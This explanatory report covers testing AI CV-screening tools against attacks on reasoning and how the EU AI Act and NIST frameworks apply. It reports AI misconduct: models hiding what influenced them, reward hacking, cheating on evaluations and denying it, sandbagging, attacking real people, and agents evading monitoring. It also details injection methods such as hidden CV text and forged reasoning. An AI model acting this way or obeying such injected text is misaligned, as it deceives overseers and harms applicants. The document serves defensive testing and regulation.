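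The proposal's rule for reviewing defences is worth keeping even without the score. An organisation would have to review a combination of model and defence before release if the defence raises the attack success rate by more than 20%. A CV-ranking firm could apply this rule with ordinary attack success rates by running the same attacks with and without each safeguard, and repeating the comparison when its supplier changes the model. The firm would not need access to the reasoning trace, but it would miss an attack such as OverThink unless it also counted tokens.

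## Can a tester rely on a model's written reasoning?

A reasoning trace can reveal that something went wrong, but a clean trace is poor evidence that nothing did. Since a test of answers alone can miss an attack on reasoning, a tester also needs evidence of how the model reached its answer. That evidence can come from three places:

| Source | What the tester does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The written trace | Reads the steps the model wrote before answering | The full trace, not a summary |
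| Matched inputs | Changes one detail of the input and compares the results | Ordinary use of the system, with enough runs to allow for chance |
| Internal measurements | Examines the numbers the model computes as it works | The model's weights, or a developer who will run the measurements |

A firm that rents its language model can always compare matched inputs, but may see little of the trace and nothing of the internals.

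Even developers with full access to a model need more than its written reasoning to explain its behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the misbehaviour of two of its own coding agents. It planned to run paired tests, restart the agents repeatedly from the same point and examine their internal activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

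### What traces leave out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning omits something that influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The hints ranged from a user's suggestion to a message saying that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

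In a further experiment, models were trained in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of their reasoning traces.

Suppose hidden text changes the scores of 40 out of 200 doctored CVs, and the ranking model discloses this as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. A tester who relied on the reasoning traces would find about 10 of the 40, and might report an attack success rate of 5% instead of 20%. Anthropic's researchers avoided this mistake because they could compare each question with its plain version.

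Studies from 2026 also suggest that a tester can't fully rely on a model's written reasoning. In forged-reasoning experiments by Hao and colleagues, models often gave unrelated explanations for answers that a planted passage had changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. The traces often contained no reasoning about the cheating, and when asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time (Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026)).

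A trace can also mislead when it gives many reasons. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

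A model's written reasoning is sometimes more accurate than its answer. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its own written reasoning. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* gives an example in which a model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of those to wrong ones. Someone who saw only the submission would have concluded that the model didn't know the material.

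### When a model has to write its steps down

The best argument for traces comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and 40 other researchers. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it produces. On a long enough problem, it has to write intermediate results into the trace in some form so that later steps can use them, much as a person does long division on paper.

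This is compatible with Anthropic's findings. A model can choose a suggested answer without working anything out, so it could follow the hint without writing about it. An attack that needs twenty dependent steps would be much harder to leave out of the written reasoning.

The paper's subtitle calls this opportunity "fragile", since new designs or training methods could remove it. The paper recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of traces (quoted in Galetti, 2026, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*).

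In early 2026 the evidence was still fairly reassuring. OpenAI and several universities gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported in March that the models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of reasoning traces. Models that can barely change their reasoning traces when asked are unlikely to be faking them to mislead testers.

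That changed within months. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure a model's ability to reshape its trace when instructed, so they don't show how often it does so unprompted.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's December report, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Monitorability here means how well monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the findings, which come from pre-release tests of models.

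One of the tests is directly relevant to Korbak's argument. Researchers gave models maths problems and didn't let them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

A recruiter can read a CV in a few minutes, so a strong model may be able to score one applicant without writing anything down, although maths problems are an imperfect guide to recruitment. An agent that compares 300 applications and arranges interviews over several days is more likely to need written notes. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Recent models also still struggle to keep a topic out of reasoning traces of tens of thousands of words.

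A tester can check whether a particular system needs its written reasoning if the supplier lets them switch it off or shorten it. If the CV tool ranks applicants just as well without the reasoning, it doesn't need it, and finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

All three sources of evidence are also less reliable if the model behaves differently when tested. "Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that this can distort results because a model may deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

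In one pre-release test, AISI found that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't mean the model concluded that it was being tested, and the figure doesn't show whether considering the possibility changed its behavior.

Other experiments show that a model's written reasoning can affect its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, edited reasoning traces to remove or add statements that the situation was a test. The Decoder reports that covert rule-breaking became more common when they removed such statements and less common when they added them. A developer who tested only models that suspected a test would therefore have underestimated covert rule-breaking.

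Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising and suggests that it may depend on what the model thinks the test is about. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for choosing between models even though the absolute rates were inaccurate.

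A measured attack success rate can be far too low if the model recognises most of the test cases. For example, a CV-ranking model might obey hidden instructions 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises a quarter of the test cases, the measured rate is 4%, close to the true 5%. If it recognises 96% of them, the measured rate is about 1.2%, and a firm with a limit of 2% would release a tool that breaches it. Running more cases of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

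Firms seldom know the difference between the two rates. Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems fair, because without that estimate readers can't tell how much to correct the results.

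When a model's written reasoning may be unreliable, bad test results deserve more weight than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Their own case supports this, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. As Redwood Research argues, a good result provides little reassurance if the assessment wouldn't have caught a misaligned model.

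Alignment evaluations often put a model in a dramatic, invented scenario, but a doctored CV uploaded through the ordinary form looks much more like normal work, so the 96% figure probably overstates the problem for a recruitment tool. However, 300 near-identical applications from the same invented person might well look artificial. The firm should vary them, keep their details consistent and check after release whether the tool behaves as it did in the tests. It also needs to refresh the cases, because OpenAI warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as a test.

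Testers can measure both how a model behaves and whether it can recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish tests from real use.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model works, it represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that translates activations into English, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two further copies of the model, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain. One copy receives an activation and describes it in words. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that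 lead to a close match, measured as:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect match. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't reward a description for being true, so the researchers looked for independent evidence that the descriptions were accurate. In one experiment, the tool's description mentioned "rabbit" before Claude Opus 4.6 could end a line of verse with the word. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned the change back into numbers and added them to the model's activations. The model then replaced "rabbit" about half the time, usually with "mouse" or "house". The description had evidently captured some, but not all, of what influenced the output.

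Test awareness is harder to confirm because nobody can observe what a model believes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead checked that its measure of awareness fell, as expected, when researchers rewrote test inputs to be more realistic. The paper reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions. The rate was below 1% in real conversations. In the destructive-action test, the model never mentioned this awareness in words, so a tester reading only the traces would have put the rate at zero.

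The tool also produces false details. One description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. A tester can easily catch such errors by checking the input, but might not notice a false statement about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

The compute required is another obstacle, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens per description, describing one activation for every token of a 2,000-token trace would take 600,000 tokens.

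The tool helps, but investigators still miss a lot with it. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic is investing in these methods anyway because more of a model's reasoning may now happen without appearing in the trace, and Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. But the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with the error rates and costs above.

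Simpler measurements, such as probes, may be more practical for routine testing. A probe is a small classifier that detects one pattern in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is exploiting a flaw in its scoring. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has an interest in the result. Probes also detect only what their makers trained them to detect.

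### What a tester can conclude from each source

A suspicious trace is a good reason to investigate. If the CV tool's trace credits an applicant with ten years' experience and the visible CV shows two, the tester has found an error and the likely place where it entered. A trace with no such step supports only the conclusion that nothing went wrong in the reasoning the model wrote down. It is stronger evidence when the tester has shown that the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning.

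Comparing matched inputs can show that a detail changed the result, whatever the written reasoning contains. Suppose a tester has the model score the same CV 20 times with a hidden line and 20 times without it. If the average is 74 with the line and 61 without it, and repeated runs usually differ by only two or three points, the line almost certainly caused the difference. A third version, in which the hidden line contains a false fact but no instruction, would help show whether the model followed an instruction or miscounted the candidate's experience. This method finds only the influences that the tester thought to vary, and if the model recognises all the versions as tests, the measured effect may differ from the effect in real use.

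Internal measurements can suggest explanations for a model's behaviour that its written reasoning and answers would not. A tester should treat a description such as "the model suspects a test" as a lead, then vary the inputs to see whether behaviour changes as the description implies. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, expects such methods to be able to demonstrate misalignment, but says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

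Most makers of CV-ranking tools should therefore rely mainly on matched inputs for evidence about a model's reasoning, and use its written reasoning to decide which details to vary next. A firm that runs a downloadable model can also use probes if it first tests them on its own applications.

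## How far do the rules reach attacks on reasoning?

Neither the AI Act nor the NIST framework has a separate category for attacks on reasoning. Both still cover most of these attacks, because corrupting a model's reasoning usually also changes an answer, slows the system down or produces a false explanation. The main gap is corrupted reasoning that has none of these effects in the provider's tests.

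### Verdicts on the five classes

In the table, "named" means that the text lists the attack or a very similar one, and "by effect" means that the text covers the damage the attack does without listing the attack. Only the first two columns describe legal duties. The verdicts on the draft standards are provisional because the free samples omit the requirements.

| Class of attack | Article 15(5) | Article 9 | Draft standards | NIST framework | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Attack taxonomy (AI 100-2) |
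|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context that biases a judgement | By effect, if someone planted it | By effect | Partly named | By effect | By effect | Partly named |
| Needless reasoning | By effect, if the delay defeats the system's purpose | Only if the delay can harm people | Unclear | By effect | Named | Named |
| Forged reasoning | By effect, if an outsider wrote it | By effect | By effect | By effect | By effect | By effect |
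| Hidden rules (backdoors) | Named, if planted through training | By effect | Named | Named in a note | Named | Named |
| Sound-looking rationale for a corrupted answer | Answer by effect; rationale only if displayed | By effect | Answer by effect; rationale unclear | By effect | Harm named, but not as an attack | Answer by effect |

Hidden rules are the easiest class of attack to place under the AI Act. Article 15 lists data poisoning and model poisoning, which cover a rule that someone plants in training data or in a ready-made model. A rule in the CV tool's standing instructions is neither kind of poisoning, but it alters the tool's outputs, so the general duty to resist attackers applies. Hidden rules can still be hard to find. NIST AI 100-2 (2025) describes backdoors that survive later fine-tuning and safety training, so a recruitment firm can't assume that training a downloaded model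 on its own data will remove a backdoor.

Article 9 names no attacks, so every entry in its column depends on whether the attack creates a foreseeable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must identify these risks themselves, and the rest of the Act offers little guidance on reasoning. Schnitzer and colleagues found that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not explicitly address the explainability of models or emergent behaviour (behaviour that nobody designed). A provider that considered only the risks the Act names could miss most attacks on reasoning.

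The NIST framework lets each organisation choose which attacks to test, so a firm could follow it whether it tested all five classes or only poisoning.

### Misleading context as an input

Article 15(5) protects a system's "use, outputs or performance" however the attacker gets in, and Nolte and colleagues read its list of attacks as non-exhaustive. They also propose a test for whether a weakness is specific to AI, which determines whether the paragraph's more detailed duties apply. Under this test, a weakness is specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows rules written by people.

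A simple program that adds up years of employment from the dates on a CV can't be made to count a two-week course as two years by argument, or diverted into solving a puzzle. By this test, weaknesses in a model's reasoning are almost always specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues would also read "model flaws", the vaguest item on the list, as flaws that let an attacker exploit such weaknesses. If a court agreed, the list would cover a model's tendency to accept a planted premise.

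The list also includes inputs designed to make the AI model make a mistake. In the definitions reproduced by AGORA, input data includes data that a system acquires itself, so a web page or database entry that the model looks up counts as input data, as does the CV.

Suppose an applicant sends five impressive fake applications just before the real one, hoping their high scores will raise the score of the real one. Together, the files are inputs designed to cause a mistake, even though none of them contains an instruction to the model or a false statement about the real applicant.

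If the same CV scores 61 in a new session and 70 after the five invented applications, at least one of those scores must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right one. Article 15 also requires consistent performance, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variation in a metric over time could count as consistency. A provider can measure that variation without an agreed right answer.

Sometimes nobody plans the sequence, as when five weak applicants happen to apply one after another. Paragraph 4, on errors and inconsistencies, then applies instead. Nolte and colleagues read its wording, "as resilient as possible", as slightly stricter than that of paragraph 5, because providers have more control over accidents than over attackers, though it can look more lenient. On either reading, a provider can't dismiss the problem by showing that no one intended it.

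AI 100-2 covers part of this class. NIST describes injections that make a system summarise its sources wrongly or suppress some of them, often without the user noticing. It also describes research in which a single poisoned document in a database served several of an attacker's goals. In another attack, called Crescendo, a series of harmless-looking prompts gradually leads a model past its restrictions. A tester could adapt it to recruitment by writing ten messages from an invented candidate that make a chatbot more likely to favour the candidate, then asking for an interview.

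### Delay as a loss of performance

Attacks that cause needless reasoning are harder to classify under the Act because every answer may still be correct. Suppose a firm ranks 600 CVs overnight at five seconds each, which takes 50 minutes. If 60 of them contain a puzzle that makes the tool take 20 times as long, the job takes almost two and a half hours. The recruiter still has a full ranking by morning. The attack has raised the firm's bill but arguably has not altered the tool's performance in the Act's sense, because the tool still achieves its intended purpose.

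The answer is different when a system's purpose depends on speed. Annex III also covers systems that rank emergency calls, and an extra minute per call would defeat their purpose. Nolte and colleagues support counting serious delay, since they read paragraph 5 as covering availability and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that others can't use it.

Under Article 9, the delay must also be able to harm people. A delay in handling emergency calls obviously can, and a delay in recruitment might if the tool runs out of time before it reaches some honest applicants.

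NIST addresses these attacks more explicitly. The Generative AI Profile recommends testing with sponge examples, and AI 100-2 has an entry for hidden instructions that make a model do a time-consuming task before it answers. NIST notes that such an instruction can be brief, such as a request to repeat something in a loop, so a filter that rejects unusually long CVs would miss some of these attacks. The puzzles in the OverThink experiments closely match the entry, although they distract the model and need not contain an instruction.

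### Forged steps

Article 15 refers to inputs that make the "AI model" err, rather than the whole system. A model takes its own earlier reasoning steps as input when it writes the next ones, so a forged step fits this wording reasonably well, even though the attacker is altering text that normally comes from the model itself.

Nolte and colleagues also argue that Article 15 requires providers to assess each component of a system separately, then combine the results. On this view, if a CV tool stores the reasoning trace or passes it from one model to another, its provider must assess the software that does this, because someone could change the text there. This is useful for a small firm, which may not control its supplier's model but does control its own software.

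The closest technique in AI 100-2 is prefix injection. NIST describes an attacker getting the model to begin its answer by expressing agreement, so that the rest is more likely to comply. A forged trace works on the same principle at an earlier stage, during the model's reasoning. Testing only prefix injections would not show how the model responds to a false statement halfway through that reasoning.

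### Objections to this reading

Critics of this broad reading can point out that an attack may corrupt the reasoning but leave the answer unchanged. Suppose someone plants a document in the CV tool's database that makes the tool treat career breaks as a sign of unreliability. The tester's only applicant with a career break also lacks a required licence, so the tool would have rejected that person anyway. The score and response time look normal. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the general point that many metrics measure a system's outputs but not how it reaches them.

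In this example, the tester chose the wrong case. A licensed applicant would lose an interview because of the same false premise, so the attack does alter the tool's outputs and Article 15 covers it. Testing pairs of CVs that differ only in the career break would reveal this change.

A provider would probably not breach Article 15 by missing an attack that makes a system's reasoning faulty without changing its answer in any realistic case. Recital 76, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, gives some support for covering such attacks because it refers to attempts to alter a system's "behaviour" as well as its use and performance, but a recital can't extend a binding article by itself. Still, a provider with a limited set of tests can't easily tell harmless faults from ones that will matter later.

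A lawyer could also object that paragraph 5 covers only "unauthorised third parties". Applicants qualify, but an engineer at the recruitment software firm who can edit the tool's traces may not, because an employee is not ordinarily a third party, though presumably nobody authorised the editing. Article 9 has no such restriction, so the provider must still consider the risk from the engineer if it is foreseeable.

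The draft cybersecurity standard defines an adversarial example in terms of a "small perturbation", which hardly describes a persuasive three-page document. NIST's chapter on predictive systems likewise describes adversarial examples as similar to the original. Neither definition can narrow the Act, and the draft standard's broader definitions of model evasion and data poisoning cover such a document anyway.

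Providers have a better argument about the state of the art. Nolte and colleagues explain that the appropriate level of protection under Article 8 depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Much of the research on attacks on reasoning is recent, so providers could argue that it is not yet generally acknowledged. The argument is weak for attacks that cause needless reasoning, because NIST included time-consuming tasks in its taxonomy in March 2025 and the first OverThink paper will be almost three years old when the duties start to apply.

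It is stronger for forged traces, which researchers have tested mainly on open models. It also applies to new defences such as TraceGuard, the step-by-step checker that missed more than a quarter of the attacks adapted to it. A provider could reasonably decide not to install such a checker yet, but would have trouble explaining why it had never tested its system with a puzzle hidden in a CV.

### When the product displays its reasons

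It matters legally whether a CV-ranking tool shows the recruiter reasons along with the score. The Act's definition of an AI system includes "content" among the outputs that can influence the system's surroundings, and an explanation on a recruiter's screen is meant to influence the recruiter. If an attacker makes the tool invent a reason for rejecting someone, the attacker has altered an output, even if the score would have been the same. A hidden reasoning trace is much harder to call an output if nobody outside the system reads it.

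Articles 13 and 14 add duties that concern outputs. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Schnitzer and colleagues list both uninterpretable output and automation bias as risks. A fluent but false explanation can cause both.

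Readability alone seems too low a standard for an explanation, since nobody can interpret a score correctly with the help of a false one. A provider could still argue that it is enough, because neither article expressly requires an explanation to match the process that produced the score. At a minimum, the provider should check the factual claims in the tool's explanations against the CVs, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

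It is much harder to check whether the stated reasons decided the outcome. An explanation might truthfully mention an applicant's short work history even though hidden text in a rival's CV decided the ranking. Testers can detect such an influence by comparing inputs that differ in only one respect, if they think to vary the right one.

*Regulating AI Agents* explains that providers must also tell deployers about known or foreseeable conditions that could affect a system's behaviour, including risks related to misuse. If a firm's tests show that hidden text produces false explanations in 5% of cases, the firm must include that finding in the instructions.

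NIST's Generative AI Profile treats this harm as an ordinary failing of language models. It warns that a model's output may include made-up logic or citations to justify its answer, which can lead people to trust the answer when they shouldn't. A firm that follows the Profile therefore has a reason to test its model's explanations even if it considers an attack unlikely.

### What a rejected applicant can demand

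Under the text in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation if the deployer based it on the output of a high-risk Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure systems are excluded. A rejected job applicant would probably qualify.

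The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention a reasoning trace, and an employer could probably comply without providing one. But the employer may well repeat the reasons the tool displayed, so an attack that corrupted those reasons could mislead the applicant as well as the recruiter.

Such a request could expose some attacks. If the employer passes on the tool's claim that an applicant has no forklift licence, the applicant knows whether that is true, but a claim that they seemed less committed than others is almost impossible to check. The right also does little to expose cheating by successful applicants. Someone who got an interview by hiding text in their CV has no reason to ask for an explanation, and the honest applicant who lost out will receive an explanation of their own rejection,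 which may not mention the other CV.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, campaigned for the right to explanation. On its view, a persuasive but false explanation would not comply, because it would lead the applicant to contest the wrong point. This is a sensible reading of "meaningful" in Article 86, but the Article does not say so explicitly.

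According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, EU or national law can also create exceptions to the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Data protection law, for example, entitles people to information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions.

If displayed explanations carry more legal risk than hidden traces, a provider might prefer to show only a score. That is also risky under Article 13, because a recruiter may be unable to interpret a score on its own. Employers will also want a tool that helps them answer requests under Article 86.

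### Agents and gradual manipulation

Agents make the problem of gradual influence more serious because they act on their judgements. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office vending machine. The model found suppliers for the drinks that employees wanted, but it gave steep discounts when employees asked and failed to detect that they were exploiting its pricing. Anthropic later improved the system, which then did much better in the company's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

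The paper argues that Article 15's list of attacks suits agents poorly. The list covers tampering with data, models or inputs at specific points, but an attacker can exploit an agent over a long period through actions that each look innocent. Article 15 also requires accuracy, which presupposes a right answer, and there may be none when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance. The robustness requirement fits agents better, but the Act describes robustness mainly in terms of backup systems, fail-safe plans and feedback loops, which don't address an agent whose objectives change as it works.

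This criticism is more convincing about the list than about the article as a whole. The general duty in paragraph 5 isn't tied to a particular moment or input, so it applies if applicants alter a recruitment agent's outputs by spending two weeks persuading it to lower its standards. But the list gives the provider little indication that it should test for this. A firm that worked through the items one at a time might submit 300 separate CVs and never try a two-week correspondence.

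*Regulating AI Agents* treats Article 9 as a partial corrective because it requires risk management throughout a system's life. The provider therefore has to respond to failures that appear only after release. The paper's example is adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which colluded to increase margins at drivers' expense. A provider that tested one of these algorithms in isolation could easily have missed the collusion.

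But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, and according to the paper, this limit may exclude harm from interactions the provider did not foresee. The limit matters less for published attacks on reasoning, since a provider can hardly call those unforeseeable.

Deployers could do a lot to contain the damage from an attack. An employer, for example, can decide whether its recruitment agent only suggests interview dates or sends job offers by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act requires little of deployers, given how much control they have. They must monitor the system, keep logs and follow the provider's instructions, so the provider should state in those instructions which permissions its tests covered.

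### Official guidance that mentions reasoning

According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the examples of emerging safety measures in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI include techniques that make a model's reasoning easier for human reviewers to understand. The maker of a CV-ranking tool might benefit if its supplier adopts these techniques, but the code places no such expectation on the maker.

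For high-risk systems, the Commission could use its guidelines on Article 15 to settle whether a displayed explanation counts as an output, and whether providers must test how earlier inputs affect later judgements.

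## How would a provider test one system under both frameworks?

A provider can run one set of tests for both the AI Act and the NIST framework if it records which requirement each step serves. The firm, thresholds and results in the example below are imaginary.

A small firm sells a CV-screening tool to employers, so the tool is high-risk under the employment heading of Annex III. It runs on a reasoning model that the firm rents through an API. The tool compares a PDF CV with a vacancy, gives it a score from 0 to 100 with three reasons, and shortlists applicants who score 70 or more. The firm can see how many reasoning tokens it pays for, but not the reasoning trace.

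| Step | What the firm does | AI Act | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | States what the tool is for and what must not happen | Article 9(2) | Map |
| Attackers | Lists who could interfere and what they control | Articles 9(2), 15(5) | Map; AI 100-2 |
| Attack set | Builds doctored applications by category | Article 15(5) | MEASURE 2.7 |
| Metrics | Chooses what to count | Articles 9(8), 13, 15 | MEASURE 2.5, 2.7, 2.9 |
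| Thresholds | Fixes the pass marks before testing | Article 9(5), 9(8) | MEASURE 2.6 |
| Runs | Tests the whole tool, with and without attacks | Article 9(6), 9(8) | MEASURE 1.3, 2.3 |
| Fixes | Repairs weaknesses and checks for side effects | Article 9(4), 9(5) | Manage |
| Retest | Repeats the tests with new cases | Article 9(8) | MEASURE 2.7 |
| Release decision | Judges the remaining risk | Articles 9(5), 43 | MANAGE 1.1, 1.4 |

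### What counts as a failure

In ordinary penetration testing, a tester usually succeeds by getting into a system or taking control of part of it. An applicant who fools a CV tool does neither. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) therefore proposes counting an attack as successful if someone with realistic abilities makes the AI behave in a way that violates one of the system's operational objectives.

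The objectives have to be specific enough to test. "The tool should be fair" is too vague, so the firm writes three:

- Content that a recruiter can't see must not move an applicant onto the shortlist.
- One application must not hold up the others.
- The reasons shown to the recruiter must be true of the CV.

This definition excludes ordinary mistakes. If the tool overlooks a nursing diploma in an honest CV, it has an accuracy problem, which Article 15 also covers, but nobody has attacked it.

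The definition also lets a provider report fewer failures by choosing narrow objectives. Suppose hidden text raises an applicant's score from 52 to 64, but the applicant still misses the shortlist. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would call this "behavioural susceptibility". An employer with a cut-off of 60 would have interviewed that person. The provider should therefore record every change in score as well as every violation.

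### Attackers and the attack set

Applicants are the most obvious attackers. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Their detector flagged hidden content in 2,030 of them, about 1%. More than 90% of these contained no instructions to the AI, only hidden material such as lists of skills or invented experience. Testing only for hidden commands would therefore miss the most common kind of attack.

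The researchers assume that an applicant controls everything in the PDF and knows that employers use AI, but can't see the tool's code or instructions. The firm adopts this description and adds an applicant who applies repeatedly and learns from each result. It also lists recruiters and its own staff, who have more access.

The provider borrows the design of its attack set from *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested four categories of hidden content: direct instructions, keywords, invented experience, and text that pretends to relax the job requirements. It tested each category in four places in the CV, for 16 combinations. An attack succeeded if the model put the applicant in a higher class than it had without the attack.

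The categories gave very different results. Against GPT-4o Mini, fake changes to the job requirements worked 97.5% of the time and hidden keywords 6.6%. An average would hide this difference, so the firm sets a threshold for each category. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting and about 20% at its high one, so the firm's test results would no longer apply if it later chose a lower setting to save money.

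The firm also adds attacks on reasoning, such as harmless puzzles that waste computation and series of invented applications meant to bias the next score. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a ready-made set of 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition. Evaluation on the full set is available on request. The attacks target agents that use tools, write code or operate computers, so they are more useful for comparing suppliers' models than for testing a CV scorer.

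### How many attempts are enough

In each trial, the firm first submits a clean CV from an invented applicant who scores below 60, then the same CV with hidden content. The attack succeeds if the second version reaches 70. The ten-point gap prevents the tool's ordinary variation from looking like a successful attack. Comparing the two versions also avoids having to decide the right score, which people often disagree about. Three experienced annotators in the study by Mu and colleagues gave the same verdict on only 41% of applications, even with just two verdicts to choose from.

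If the true attack success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is:

(1 − p)^n

If the true success rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no successes in 299 trials is 0.99^299, or 4.95%, so 299 trials without a success put the true rate below 1% at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same calculation and shows how quickly the required number of trials rises. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

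The firm wants this assurance for each of its four categories of hidden content, so it needs 4 × 299 = 1,196 doctored CVs. It must also decide in advance whether to tolerate any successful attacks. Allowing one in a category would require 473 trials in that category, instead of 299, to support the same claim.

The trials also have to be independent. If the firm makes 299 files by writing 30 CVs and producing about ten versions of each, it learns less than the number suggests, because similar files tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur gives a standard correction:

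effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of versions per CV and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 299 files provide about as much information as 157 independent files, so the firm could claim only that the rate is below roughly 1.9%. The firm therefore uses a different applicant and different wording for each file.

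The same arithmetic applies to other people's results. Zhang and colleagues manually checked 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both of their detectors had cleared and found no hidden content. That result is compatible with hidden content in up to 3% of the cleared CVs, or about 1,800, which is twice as many as the detectors flagged in that sample. The researchers are therefore right to call their 1% figure a lower bound.

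### Repeated and adaptive attacks

An applicant can send the same doctored CV to many employers. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is:

1 − 0.98^25 = 40%

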